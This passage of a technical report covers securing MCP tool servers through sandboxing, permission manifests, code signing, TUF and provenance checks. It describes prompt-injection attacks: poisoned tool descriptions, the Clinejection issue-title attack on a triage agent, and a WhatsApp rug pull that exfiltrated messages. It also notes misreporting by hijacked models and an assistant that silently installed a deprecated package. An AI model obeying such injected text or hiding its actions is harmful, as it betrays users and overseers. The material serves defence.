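For the invoice server, the five layers could look like this:

| Permission | Setting | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | `read_invoice` and `send_invoice`, each with an invoice number as its only argument | The host's allowlist and the server's code |
| Files | Read the invoice folder and the server's own program files, and write nothing | The sandbox |
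| Programs | Start none | The sandbox |
| Network | The mail service's address only | The egress allowlist |
| Mail token | The "send mail" scope only, with a short life | The mail service |
| Recipients | Addresses on the customer list | The server's lookup and, where available, an outgoing rule on a separate mail account |
| Frequency | One email per invoice per day, unless the bookkeeper approves more | The host |

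Both the tool server and the mail account need to enforce the recipient rule. The server checks each recipient against the customer list, which stops a manipulated model from emailing anyone else, but a malicious server could skip this check. An outgoing rule on the mail account also restricts a malicious server. The customer list belongs in the server's settings, where the model can't edit it.

A hijacked model with these permissions could still:

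- read every invoice in the folder and copy the contents into the conversation, from which another server's tools could send them elsewhere;
- send a genuine invoice to its customer too early, or after the firm has cancelled it;
- fail to send an invoice and tell the bookkeeper that it did;
- misreport an amount or a due date in its answer to the bookkeeper.

It could not mail an invoice to a stranger, open the tax records or read the inbox. The first remaining problem disappears if the bookkeeper connects no other server that can send data out. For the others, a person would have to compare the model's account with the mail service's records.

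A malicious server could do more with the same permissions, because the token lets it send the customers any message, including one with false bank details.

### AgentBound: a manifest for each server

Few users will write such a table for every server they install. Phone users don't need to write one, because each app comes with a list of the permissions it needs and the phone enforces it. In their study of caller identity, Huang and colleagues contrast this with MCP, where each developer decides whether and how to check authorization.

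*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapts Android's approach to permissions for tool servers. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file that lists general capabilities such as "read files" or "connect to the network". When the server starts, the user turns these into specific permissions, such as access to one folder or one web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a Docker container with only those permissions. If an agent requests a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound stops the server.

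AgentBound makes only the chosen folders visible in the container. It also looks up the IP address of each permitted website and blocks all other addresses. It installs the server's package before these network rules take effect, so any code that runs during installation probably has unrestricted internet access.

To save developers work, the researchers had language models write the manifests. One model read each server's code and documentation five times, drafting a manifest each time, and a second model merged the drafts. The researchers did this for 296 of the most popular servers, then ran two checks on the results.

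In the first, they sent manifests to the maintainers of 96 servers. Of the 21 maintainers who gave a verdict, 17 accepted the manifest as it was, which gives the reported accuracy of 80.9%. Another 71 never replied.

In the second, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The automatic manifests agreed with these on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions (17 capabilities for each server), or 96.4%. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most servers need only a few capabilities and an empty manifest would agree on roughly four fifths of the decisions. A more useful measure is that 28 of the 48 automatic manifests matched exactly and 20 contained at least one error.

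The kind of error matters too. According to the paper, 23 of the 29 errors were capabilities that the automatic manifest left out, and 6 were capabilities it added. An omission may stop the server from working, while an addition gives it unnecessary permission. But the paper also reports a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.96. With $TP$ for capabilities correctly listed, $FP$ for those added and $FN$ for those left out:

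$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

If omissions outnumber additions, recall calculated across all servers must be lower than precision. The reported recall is higher, so it's unclear which kind of error is more common.

The manifests list file reading for 74.1% of servers, whereas Li and colleagues' scanner, described in the previous section, found file calls in 24% of applications. Popular servers may well use files more often, and the scanner skipped third-party libraries, so it would have missed any file calls there. The language models may also have listed too much, and one maintainer replied that the server didn't need the file access in its manifest. Still, the share of servers that could do without file access is probably smaller than the earlier scan suggests.

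The researchers tested the sandbox on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound blocked the attacks in eight servers and some of the attacks in a ninth, including attempts to contact unlisted addresses and open files outside the permitted folders. It missed the other five, in which the attack either needed no extra permission or affected only the model. One of these used a poisoned tool description with instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different server.

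The container added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's start-up time. Once the server was running, each operation took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux. A user wouldn't notice either delay next to the time a language model takes to answer.

### MCPGuard-Dynamic: rules in the kernel

Meta released MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source sandbox for MCP tool calls, in May 2026. It uses eBPF, a Linux technology that runs small programs inside the kernel. These programs can block an operation before it happens. Its rules cover which files a server can open, which programs it can start and which destinations it can contact. MCPGuard-Dynamic can also apply the rules separately for each call, so that a tool gets only the permissions for its current job.

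Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, tested it with a six-call session involving personnel, board, finance and public documents. They put random marker strings in the protected documents and recorded everything that reached the destinations. They ran honest and malicious versions of the tools under seven configurations, three times each.

One malicious version opened a direct connection to an unlisted host. The four configurations with kernel rules blocked this in all 12 trials, and the three without them allowed it in all 9. The benign version completed all six calls in every configuration. Another malicious version leaked data under all seven configurations because it sent the data to a destination that the rules permitted.

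This is good evidence that the kernel rules work as described, because the researchers propose a competing defence and had no reason to make MCPGuard-Dynamic look good. One of the three configurations that let the connection through appears to be the project's own reproduction of AgentBound. AgentBound blocked unlisted addresses in its developers' tests, so the reproduction may be weaker than the original.

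A larger test used a language model to generate 91 malicious variants of a note-reading tool. An egress allowlist of the same kind stopped all 71 that contacted an unlisted host and none of the 20 that used a permitted one. The overall rate of 78% depends entirely on the mix of variants tested, so it isn't an estimate of the share of real attacks an allowlist would stop.

Aun and colleagues measured the overhead of a layer they built that is similar to MCPGuard-Dynamic but limits files and destinations without eBPF. In all four test cases, the limits changed the median time per call by no more than about a tenth of a millisecond. MCPGuard-Dynamic's overhead may differ. A bigger practical obstacle is that its kernel rules need Linux, while many people run local servers on Windows or a Mac.

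### mcp-sec-audit: inferring what a server can do

Before restricting a stranger's server, a user needs to know what it does. The program mcp-sec-audit is designed to determine this using two methods, described in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026).

The static method reads the server's Python code and tool definitions without running anything. It searches for words and patterns from a rule file, such as commands that start another program or open a file for writing. Each match is evidence of a capability. This takes seconds, but it misses disguised code and can flag harmless code.

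The dynamic method runs the server in a Docker container. One component calls the server's tools with hostile inputs while an eBPF monitor records the files the server opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes. A second component translates the record into capabilities. The program then calculates a risk score from all the evidence and suggests restrictions, such as making a folder read-only.

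The developers tested the program on 491 samples from MCPTox, a collection of tool poisoning attacks based on 45 real servers, and it flagged 367 (74.7%). They also report a 100% detection rate for samples with explicit signs of a capability, but this adds little because the program searches for those signs. A flag would not necessarily have alarmed a user, since the program rated 92.3% of the samples as low risk even though all of them came from a collection of attacks.

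In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the static method found capabilities in both Python servers but in none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it can't yet analyze JavaScript. This is a serious gap for MCP, where JavaScript is one of the two main languages. The dynamic method flagged all nine servers.

That perfect result doesn't establish that the monitor detected the servers' flaws. Five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a misleading name. The monitor may have detected something that all these servers do, such as loading files at start-up. Testing harmless servers would settle this, but the reported tests include none, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

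Even a perfect list of capabilities would show only what a server can do, not what its job requires, which may change from task to task. The program also gives generic advice, such as "mount only required directories", so somebody still has to decide which directories are required. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, by Adam, Lu and colleagues, proposes linking analysis and enforcement more closely. Its design analyses a tool's code to find its effects, such as how it uses the network, and combines this with fine-grained sandboxes that check a policy while the tool runs.

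## The case for signing tool servers, and how signing works

The invoice server's permission table protects the bookkeeper only as long as the program that starts under it is the one the bookkeeper approved. The argument for signing starts from the way a computer stores such an approval:

1. A user grants permissions to one particular program, after judging it fit for them or relying on somebody who did.
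2. The computer records the grant under a name, such as `invoice-server`, and applies it to whatever code it finds there.
3. Anyone who can replace the code behind that name therefore gets the permissions without asking for them.

Narrow permissions don't solve this, since a replacement for the invoice server could still send customers false bank details. A signature lets the host reject the replacement before it runs. (It does nothing against prompt injection, where the genuine server carries out the harmful call.)

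For a server that never changes, a hash works well in place of a signature. The bookkeeper could record the hash of the approved release and refuse everything else, and a thief could not get around this check by stealing a key. But every update has a new hash, and the bookkeeper has nothing to compare it with. Eventually the bookkeeper will either stop updating, and keep the known flaws, or approve each new hash without checking the release. A signature extends one decision to all later releases from the same publisher. This is convenient but risky, because a later release may deserve less trust than the first.

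### One release, from build to revocation

For version 1.4.0 of the invoice server, the full procedure looks like this:

1. The publisher builds the release. A build machine packs the code into one file, together with a manifest that lists the server's name, its version and the libraries it needs.

2. The build machine computes the file's hash.

3. The publisher signs the hash, the name and the version together. If the signature left out the version, an attacker could relabel an old release as a new one.

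4. The publisher uploads the file and the signature to a registry, a public site that stores packages. The registry asks for a publishing token, which is separate from the signing key. The token is permission to upload, while users' computers rely on the key.

5. The bookkeeper's package manager (a program that downloads and installs packages) fetches both. The file may come from a mirror or a company cache, and the signature works the same way in either case.

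6. The package manager verifies the release. It has to do this before it runs any of the package's code, because many packages include scripts that run during installation.

7. It installs the server and records the publisher's key and the version. Recording an expected key and refusing any other is a form of pinning.

8. When version 1.4.1 appears, the package manager repeats the check against what it recorded. If the new version needs more permissions, the host should ask the bookkeeper again, since the earlier grant didn't include them.

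9. If a thief steals the key, or 1.4.1 turns out to be harmful, the publisher revokes it by issuing a notice that hosts can verify. A host that never receives the notice will go on trusting the key.

### Four conditions for accepting a release

The check in step 6 has four conditions:

- The signature is valid for these exact bytes.
- The signer is the party the user expects.
- The version is not older than the last one accepted.
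- Nobody with the authority to do so has revoked the key or the release.

With $K$ for the keys that the host accepts for this server, $v$ for the signed version number, $v_{\text{last}}$ for the last version accepted and $R$ for everything revoked, the test is:

$$\text{Verify}(p, H(m), \sigma) = \text{accept} \;\wedge\; p \in K \;\wedge\; v \ge v_{\text{last}} \;\wedge\; p \notin R \;\wedge\; H(m) \notin R$$

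Each condition blocks a different attack. Without the first, an attacker who breaks into a mirror needs no key to replace the invoice server with another program and leave the publisher's name on it.

If the host doesn't check whose key made the signature, an attacker can sign the malicious program with their own key. The signature is valid, so a host that shows a green mark for any valid signature will show one for this program. An attacker can also publish a server under a name that resembles a well-known server's, which the Coalition for Secure AI lists among the threats specific to MCP.

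The third condition deals with rollback. If version 1.3.0 let callers read files outside the invoice folder and 1.4.0 fixed this, the publisher's signature on 1.3.0 is still genuine. An attacker can offer the old version as an update and then exploit the flaw. (A publisher who really does want to withdraw 1.4.0 can release the old code again as 1.4.1.)

If the host ignores revocation, a thief can use a stolen key indefinitely. The thief can sign a malicious version 1.4.2, which would meet the other three conditions.

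Real checks sometimes cover only part of this. Bernstein, a program that runs AI agents, tests MCP servers before it starts them. According to Bernstein's *MCP server signing and supply-chain scan*, the test can report a missing or bad signature, an untrusted publisher, a malformed manifest or a hash that doesn't match. It can't report an old version or a revoked key, although an operator can remove a publisher from the trusted list by hand. The hash in the manifest is optional, and without it the signature covers the manifest but not the code. New installations refuse a server that fails. Existing installations at first only log a warning, so that an upgrade doesn't stop servers that people already use.

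### Who holds the key, and for how long

In the simplest arrangement, the publisher generates one key pair and uses it for years. In the version Aun and colleagues describe for MCP, the host pins the publisher's public key when it first installs a server and checks every later release against it. This requires no outside company, but the host needs a trustworthy way to get the key the first time, and a publisher who loses the private key can't sign another update that existing users will accept.

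A certificate helps users identify a publisher they haven't dealt with before. It is a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named person or firm. The authority checks the publisher's identity, and the user's operating system already contains the authority's key, so the user can recognize the publisher by name without handling any keys. The publisher still has to guard a private key, usually for a year or more, and users have to trust the authority to check identities properly.

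Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids keeping a key at all:

1. The build program generates a new key pair for this one release.
2. It proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority with a login token, for example one from GitHub that identifies the repository and the build workflow (the automated script that makes the release).
3. The authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity for about ten minutes.
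4. The build program signs the release, and a public log records the signature and the time.
5. The build program discards the private key.

A user who verifies the release months later checks that the certificate lists the expected repository and that the log entry was made within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. The publisher doesn't keep the signing key, so an intruder can't steal it later. Publishers can also use the log to notice releases they didn't make, but only after the fact and only if somebody is monitoring it.

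| | Long-lived publisher key | Certificate from an authority | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the host must know beforehand | The publisher's public key | The authority's key and the publisher's name | Sigstore's keys and the publisher's account or workflow |
| What an impostor needs | The private key | The private key, or a certificate issued in error | Control of the account or workflow at the time of signing |
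| How trust ends after a theft | The publisher gets a new key to every user | The authority revokes the certificate | The publisher regains control and tells users which releases to refuse |

Sigstore suits small projects, which rarely have a safe place to store a key, but it makes them depend on the company that runs the account or the build service. Robert similarly complains in a personal blog that trusted publishing, a related system described below, works only with the large build platforms and so makes the security of the ecosystem depend on a few providers.

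### The Update Framework

A host cannot learn from any of these arrangements which release is current. It can record the last version it accepted, but a new user's host has no such record. An attacker who controls the network can also keep offering version 1.4.0 after 1.4.1 has fixed a flaw. The old release meets the third condition because it is no older than the version the user has.

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for software repositories that addresses this with four kinds of signed file:

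- The root file lists the valid keys for every kind of file and how many of them must sign.
- The targets file lists the available packages with their hashes.
- The snapshot file lists the current version of the targets file, so that an attacker can't combine old and new lists.
- The timestamp file identifies the current snapshot and expires soon, often within a day.

Every file has a version number and an expiry date. To prevent rollback, a host rejects any file with a lower version number than one it has already seen. It also rejects expired files, so an attacker who replays old files can deceive even a new user only until the timestamp expires.

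TUF limits the damage from a stolen key in two ways. First, it gives different keys different powers. The timestamp key has to be on a server that is always online, where theft is most likely, but a thief who has only that key can't add a package. He can at most hide new releases for a while.

The second is to require several signatures. Suppose the root file needs two of three keys, and a thief has a chance $q$ of stealing each one. If the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least two is:

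$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3$$

For $q = 5\%$ this is about 0.7%. The thefts are not independent if all three keys are on the same laptop, so the scheme works only if different people keep them in different places. If one key leaks, the holders of the other two can sign a new root file that replaces the leaked key, and hosts switch to the new file without their users having to do anything.

The release format that Aun and colleagues describe uses TUF-style files to identify the current release. The npm registry, which stores JavaScript packages, uses TUF more narrowly. Sigstore reports that work on npm's attestations produced a TUF library for JavaScript. The library is used there to fetch Sigstore's own keys safely, so it doesn't protect users against an old version of a package.

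### Provenance attestations

A signature ties a release to a key but not to any source code. An expert might find nothing wrong with the invoice server's code on GitHub, while the package in the registry contains an extra file that somebody added on a laptop. Until 2023, npm users had no good way to check for this. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) explains that most package pages linked to a repository, but nobody verified the link, and it didn't lead to a specific commit (a saved state of the code).

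A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source and build process produced a release. For an npm package, it identifies the commit, the workflow file and the build run. The build service creates the attestation during that run, using an identity that the publisher can't enter manually. So someone who has only a stolen publishing token can upload a package but can't produce an attestation that it came from the project's workflow.

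The user must still specify what they expect of a signed package. Sigstore's *cosign Verification of npm Provenance, GitHub Artifact Attestations, and Homebrew Provenance* describes verification as needing the package, the signed attestation and a policy that specifies, for example, which repository the package should come from. Without a policy, the check would accept a package built from an attacker's own repository, because the attacker can easily get a genuine attestation for it.

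An attestation is evidence only of where a release came from. Gooding (2026) reports in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* that some malicious releases in the past year had valid provenance because the attackers published them through legitimate build systems.

### What registries sign and what installers check

The npm registry signs every package itself. npm acknowledged in an early post about these signatures that they rule out tampering between the registry and the user, but not tampering by the registry. npm also signs packages that a thief uploads with a stolen token, because the signature is npm's and not the publisher's.

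Provenance is a separate, optional layer. Publishers can request it when they publish, and it is automatic for those who use trusted publishing, which lets a named build workflow upload to npm with a short-lived credential instead of a stored token. They can still turn provenance off (GitHub, *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*, 2025).

An ordinary `npm install` compares the package's hash with the one the registry lists, but it doesn't check provenance. For that, users have to run `npm audit signatures`. npm's *Verifying registry signatures* lists installing the packages as a prerequisite, so the check comes after any permitted install script has run. According to npm's *Viewing package provenance*, the command returns an error if signatures or attestations are missing. Attestations are optional, though, so presumably it doesn't return an error for every package without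 one.

Other package managers can check earlier. *Package attestation*, from the cryptocurrency wallet company Ledger, recommends pnpm, an alternative to npm, because it can block an untrusted package during installation. Users have to turn on this check with the `trustPolicy` setting. If they set it to `no-downgrade`, pnpm refuses a release whose evidence of origin is weaker than that of earlier releases, according to pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*.

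PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, has accepted Sigstore-based attestations since November 2024. They are optional, and as of 2025 the standard installer, pip, compared hashes but didn't check attestations. PyPI also refuses new files for a release more than fourteen days old, so someone with a stolen token can't add a malicious file to an old release that people already trust. The rule inconveniences some maintainers, and PyPI put the number of affected projects at 56 of the 15,000 most downloaded.

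MCPB bundles are zip archives that let users install a local server in a desktop host with one click. The format's command-line program can sign a bundle and verify the signature, but publishers may distribute bundles unsigned. MCP's official registry has publishers supply the SHA-256 hash of each bundle and leaves hosts to check the downloaded file against it.

Docker's MCP catalogue lists container images, each of which packages a server with everything it needs to run. Docker builds and signs some images itself, with provenance, and the servers' publishers build others. As of 2025, Docker's gateway program verified signatures only if the user turned the check on.

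Publishers of all four kinds of package can provide some proof of origin, but installers mostly don't require it. If someone steals a publishing token and releases a package without a signature or attestation, the omission will usually go unnoticed.

### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. It is a host rather than a tool server, but its command-line version is an npm package, like many local tool servers.

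In December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an AI agent, based on Claude, to sort issues on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by posting an issue, and the issue's title went straight into its prompt. The agent could run commands on the build machine, which sorting issues doesn't require. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that a malicious issue title could get the agent to run an attacker's code. The attack worked every time he tried it on a copy of the repository.

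The agent could read the code and write to issues on GitHub, but it couldn't change the code. However, its workflow shared stored build files with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions, and an attacker could use those files to reach the second workflow and its publishing tokens. The npm token for nightly versions could also publish ordinary releases, because both used the same package. Khan recommended limiting the agent to reading files and running a few GitHub commands, and publishing nightly versions as a separate package with its own credentials.

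Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Several further messages brought no fix, and he published his findings on 9 February. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, says that the maintainers removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing the tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token. The management page they checked showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the exposed one. The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials. He passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

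On 17 February, at 11:26 UTC, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0. The main program was byte for byte the same as in version 2.2.3. The only changes were a new version number and an added install script that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that the security company StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release after 14 minutes. The maintainers replaced it about eight hours after it appeared, when it had been downloaded roughly 4,000 times.

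The harm seems to have been small. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, points out that the script neither installed nor started OpenClaw's background service. Likhith calls OpenClaw dangerous to install silently because that service can run commands and read credentials. Nobody has publicly identified the culprit. Rizwan presents the agent's flaw as the way the token leaked, while Khan says only that the culprit presumably exploited it.

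Checking the npm signature wouldn't have helped users catch the release, because the registry data that Plate reproduces shows that the same npm key signed both 2.3.0 and a legitimate nightly version. Users might have noticed, though, that 2.3.0 lacked the nightly version's provenance attestation and came from an ordinary account instead of GitHub's build service. Plate advises users to watch for attestations that suddenly disappear.

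That advice works only if earlier releases had attestations, and the sources conflict on this. Likhith writes that all earlier legitimate releases came through trusted publishing. Rizwan writes that versions from 2.4.0 onwards "now include" attestations, which suggests that the attestations were new. Cline also said, in an email that Khan reproduces, that its own accounts published the npm versions up to 9 February.

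The nightly version in Plate's comparison has a name ending in 1771330659. If that is a Unix timestamp, it means 12:17 UTC on 17 February, 51 minutes after 2.3.0 came out, so the comparison doesn't show whether earlier versions had attestations. But StepSecurity's alert came before that time, and if the missing attestation helped to trigger it, as Likhith reports, at least one earlier version must have had one. The most likely explanation is that Cline had begun using trusted publishing shortly before the attack, perhaps only for nightly versions.

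A user with pnpm's `no-downgrade` setting would then have been safe only if pnpm counted those versions. A stricter rule that refuses any release without an attestation would have blocked 2.3.0 either way, but it would also block the many harmless packages that have none. Even `no-downgrade` causes false alarms. *Trust policy downgrades*, from the documentation of the package manager aube, mentions maintainers who publish a release by hand and projects that automate only some of their version lines.

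Two cruder measures might have protected more people. pnpm now waits a day by default before installing a new release, and 2.3.0 was available for only eight hours. Since version 12, npm has turned off install scripts from dependencies by default, a change GitHub announced in July in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). That would probably have stopped this script, though a more determined attacker could have put the code in the main program, to run when the user started Cline.

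Cline's maintainers could have prevented the release by disabling publishing by token when they enabled trusted publishing, but Plate found no sign that they had. Some projects had a reason to keep tokens at the time. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), a package could have only one trusted publishing configuration until September 2026. Maintainers with separate workflows for stable and test versions had to find a workaround or keep a long-lived token.

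Cline now publishes to npm only through GitHub's build service and keeps no long-lived npm tokens. When it replaces a credential, it tests that the old one no longer works instead of relying on a management page. From around January 2027, npm plans to stop everyone from publishing directly with tokens that skip two-factor authentication. These tokens will only be able to submit a release, which a person must approve with a second factor. If Cline's stolen token skipped two-factor authentication, as tokens in automated workflows usually do, the thief would also have needed a maintainer's approval under this rule.

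## Does the signature cover what actually runs?

The four conditions for accepting a release all concern the bytes of one package. A tool call depends on more than that, and each part could have its own signature:

| What somebody signs | What the signature ties down | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| The package | The server's own files in one release | The libraries it uses, and any code it downloads later |
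| The dependencies | The exact version of every library | Any code the server downloads while it runs |
| The tool definition | The text the model reads | The code behind the tool |
| The remote service | Usually who runs it, and with special hardware which code it started with | What it does with the data it receives |
| Each message | The content of one call or result | The code that answers the call, and the reason the model made it |

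### The package

A signature on a package covers the files inside it, but those files can fetch more code once they run. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) reports on an investigation by the security company Apiiro of two servers that supposedly looked up users' points on cryptocurrency exchanges. In Apiiro's test, the server downloaded its harmful component about 18 seconds after launch. A user who compared the server's hash with the one in the repository would have found a match, because the harmful component wasn't in the repository. Approving tools one by one didn't help either, since the download happened before any tool call. An egress allowlist with only the exchange's address would probably have blocked the download.

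A valid signature on one file also does not cover the file next to it. IT之家's *速查* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes fake copies of popular agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for a coding assistant. The attackers got a genuine updater with a valid signature to load their own library. Signing the whole archive avoids this particular problem if the host also checks whose key made the signature.

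Pinning a hash works only if the host enforces the pin. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* claims that a flaw in four major coding agents let an attacker swap a trusted plugin for a malicious one despite a pinned hash.

### Dependencies

Corelight, a network security company, found that a server in its own lab had run with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks (Help Net Security, *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, November 2026). The server's configuration specified one fixed release, and nobody edited it. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, a library for login tokens and MCP's own development kit. If the publisher had signed the release, the signature would have been valid all 15 times.

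The cause was uvx, a launcher that downloads and runs a Python package with one line of configuration. It works roughly like this:

1. The host's configuration tells uvx to start a certain server at a certain version.
2. uvx downloads that version. The package comes with a list of the libraries it needs, often as ranges such as "version 2 or later".
3. uvx chooses versions that fit the ranges, normally the newest on PyPI, and installs them together with the server in a folder called an environment.
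4. Later starts reuse this environment from a cache. When uvx has to build a new one, it chooses the versions again.

Developers can prevent this drift with a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every library. One community server in Corelight's study had a lock file, but uvx skipped it and used the version ranges instead, so roughly 60 packages could change with every rebuild.

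Common advice is to put the version number in the launch command. Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* points out that this takes ten extra characters and stops the server from updating before somebody has read the changes. It's worth doing, but Corelight's server already had a fixed version, and fixing a package's version doesn't fix the versions of its dependencies.

Frequent rebuilds matter because attackers' releases often stay up only briefly. Corelight's assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts used the cache, but the cache still held 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days. Suppose an attacker publishes a malicious version of one library and the registry removes it after eight hours, about as long as the malicious Cline release was available. If $w$ is the time it stays up and $T$ the time between rebuilds, the chance that a rebuild falls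 within those hours is:

$$\frac{w}{T} = \frac{8}{48} \approx 17\%$$

A user who rebuilds once a year would have a chance of about 0.1%. (Both figures assume that the server's ranges allow the malicious version and that the rebuild times have nothing to do with the attack.)

Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, about two-thirds, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry on every launch, on every install or whenever somebody builds a container image. The risk differs a lot between these cases, since a user who installs a server once and keeps it is exposed on one day, while a launcher may expose the user every few days. The 35 servers aren't a random sample, so the two-thirds figure is only a rough guide to how common the problem is.

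### Freezing the dependencies

In Corelight's remedy, the administrator pins the server to one commit, installs it once from a lock file with hashes, starts the installed program directly instead of through the launcher, and turns off update checks. Corelight did this for five servers. Over the next two weeks the assistant started them 457 times, and each server's list of installed packages always matched the list from installation day.

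This is the expected result, since nothing in the new setup should fetch packages, but it is useful because it shows that no forgotten update mechanism did so. However, the comparison may have been less strict than hashing every file. If the lists contained only names and versions, as package lists usually do, somebody could have edited an installed library without changing its entry.

A lock file also lets a single signature cover the dependencies. With $m$ for the server's package and $d_1, \dots, d_n$ for its libraries, the publisher signs the hashes of the libraries together with the package:

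$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(s, H(m, H(d_1), \dots, H(d_n)))$$

If anyone changes a library, its hash no longer matches the one on the list. The installer can detect this only if it uses the list, and in Corelight's case a good list went unused. Container images avoid the problem because they already contain the libraries, so a signature on the image covers them too.

Freezing a server's packages keeps out the fixes that a rebuild would bring in, as well as any malicious release. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions uvx would have chosen that day, and some of them were important for security. James Lagermann, who found the drift, checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates affected ones the next morning. A security company can do that, but the bookkeeper almost certainly won't. Freezing makes sense for the bookkeeper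 only if the publisher regularly issues a new release with a new lock file.

Some servers will never get another release. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) covers a study by Glow Labs of sessions in which coding assistants installed or suggested deprecated servers. Anthropic's reference servers, which the maintainers archived in May 2025, had four serious flaws. The worst, in a server that lets a model control a web browser, allowed a prompt injection to start any program on the computer, although the user had approved only browsing. The maintainers declined to fix it because nobody maintains that code any more.

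The deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. Each download could exactly match what the publisher released and so pass a hash or signature check. The host needs a separate warning that the release is no longer safe to use, such as a revocation notice. Warning the model may not be enough. In one session, an assistant looked up a package, read that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user.

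### Tool definitions

A server can send the model a different tool definition every time the host asks for one. In April 2025, Invariant Labs used this to steal messages in the WhatsApp demonstration mentioned earlier. Its malicious server first offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day, and the user approved it. On a later start, the server sent a new definition with instructions for using the separate, trusted WhatsApp server. The model followed them and sent the user's message history to the attackers' number, without needing to call the malicious server's own tool.

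This is a rug pull, a harmful change to a tool or its definition after the user has approved it. Signing the definitions wouldn't have stopped it by itself, because the attackers wrote both versions and could have signed both with the same key. Catching the change required comparing the new text with the approved text.

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose combining the two. The publisher signs the whole definition, including the tool's description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. Any change requires a new version and a new signature. When the host receives a definition, it goes through these steps:

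1. It verifies the signature with the publisher's public key and rejects the tool if this fails.
2. It looks for an earlier approval. If there is none, it asks the user to approve the tool.
3. If the version number is the same as before, it compares the hash of the definition with the stored hash. If they differ, it logs possible tampering and asks the user again.
4. If the version is newer, it asks the user to approve the new version.
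5. If the version is older, it logs a warning. Whether to allow it is up to the host's policy.
6. It stores the version, the hash and the permissions for next time.

With these steps in place, the WhatsApp attack would have led to a new approval request. A user who read it would have found instructions about WhatsApp in a tool for daily facts. Many users won't read these requests, especially if they get one whenever a publisher corrects a spelling mistake. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that hosts need to design them carefully.

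The procedure also has a gap in step 5, where the pseudocode has the host log the warning and then store the older version as approved. A host that copied this literally would accept a rollback to a definition with a known flaw. Step 3 is lenient too. If definitions are supposed to be immutable, a changed text under an old version number is a good reason to reject the tool outright.

A larger problem is that the signature covers the tool's definition, not the code that runs. The paper's example of a rug pull is a wallpaper tool whose provider keeps the name "v1.0" but changes the program on the server so that it also uploads financial documents. The description and input format can stay the same, so the hash does too, and ETDI doesn't detect the change. The paper suggests adding a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the answers it gives. This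 would catch a new input field, but not a program that takes the same inputs, gives the same answers and also copies files.

ETDI is best regarded as a proposal with a prototype. Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that it is feasible, but they report no tests against attacks, no timings and no study of how users respond to repeated approval requests.

A simpler check, which doesn't require publishers to do anything, is mcpseal, a program that runs between the host and its tool servers. According to its documentation, it records a hash of every tool definition, checks the hash whenever a server sends the definition again, and blocks any definition that has changed before it reaches the host. It then shows the old and new descriptions side by side. This would have blocked the changed definition in the WhatsApp attack if the user had already been running mcpseal. It offers no protection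 if the definition was already malicious when mcpseal first recorded it.

Even if a tool's definition never changes, approving it doesn't restrict the arguments later passed to the tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes a test of Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code by OX Security, a company that sells software security products. A malicious server requested a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a file of the kind that often holds passwords and got it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour of "always allow". To limit an approval to a particular folder or recipient, a host would have to store that folder or recipient along with the definition's hash.

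### Tool definitions in the July 2026 specification

ETDI said in 2025 that MCP tool definitions came with no way to verify their origin or integrity. The July 2026 revision of MCP doesn't appear to have added one. Its list of changes includes no signatures or hashes for definitions and no requirement to ask the user again when a definition changes.

The revision does require servers to state how long a host may keep a list of tools before requesting it again. Hosts can also subscribe to notices that the list has changed. Both help an honest server keep hosts up to date, but a malicious server can change its list without sending a notice.

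Two other changes would make a separate check easier to build. Servers should now return their tools in a fixed order, and the list no longer varies between connections. A host can therefore hash the whole list without false alarms from reordering.

The new caching rules are another reason for signing. A server can mark its list as public, which lets shared caches between the server and the host store it. Encryption protects the list on its way to and from the cache, but whoever runs the cache could alter the text. The host could detect this if the publisher had signed the definitions.

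### Remote services

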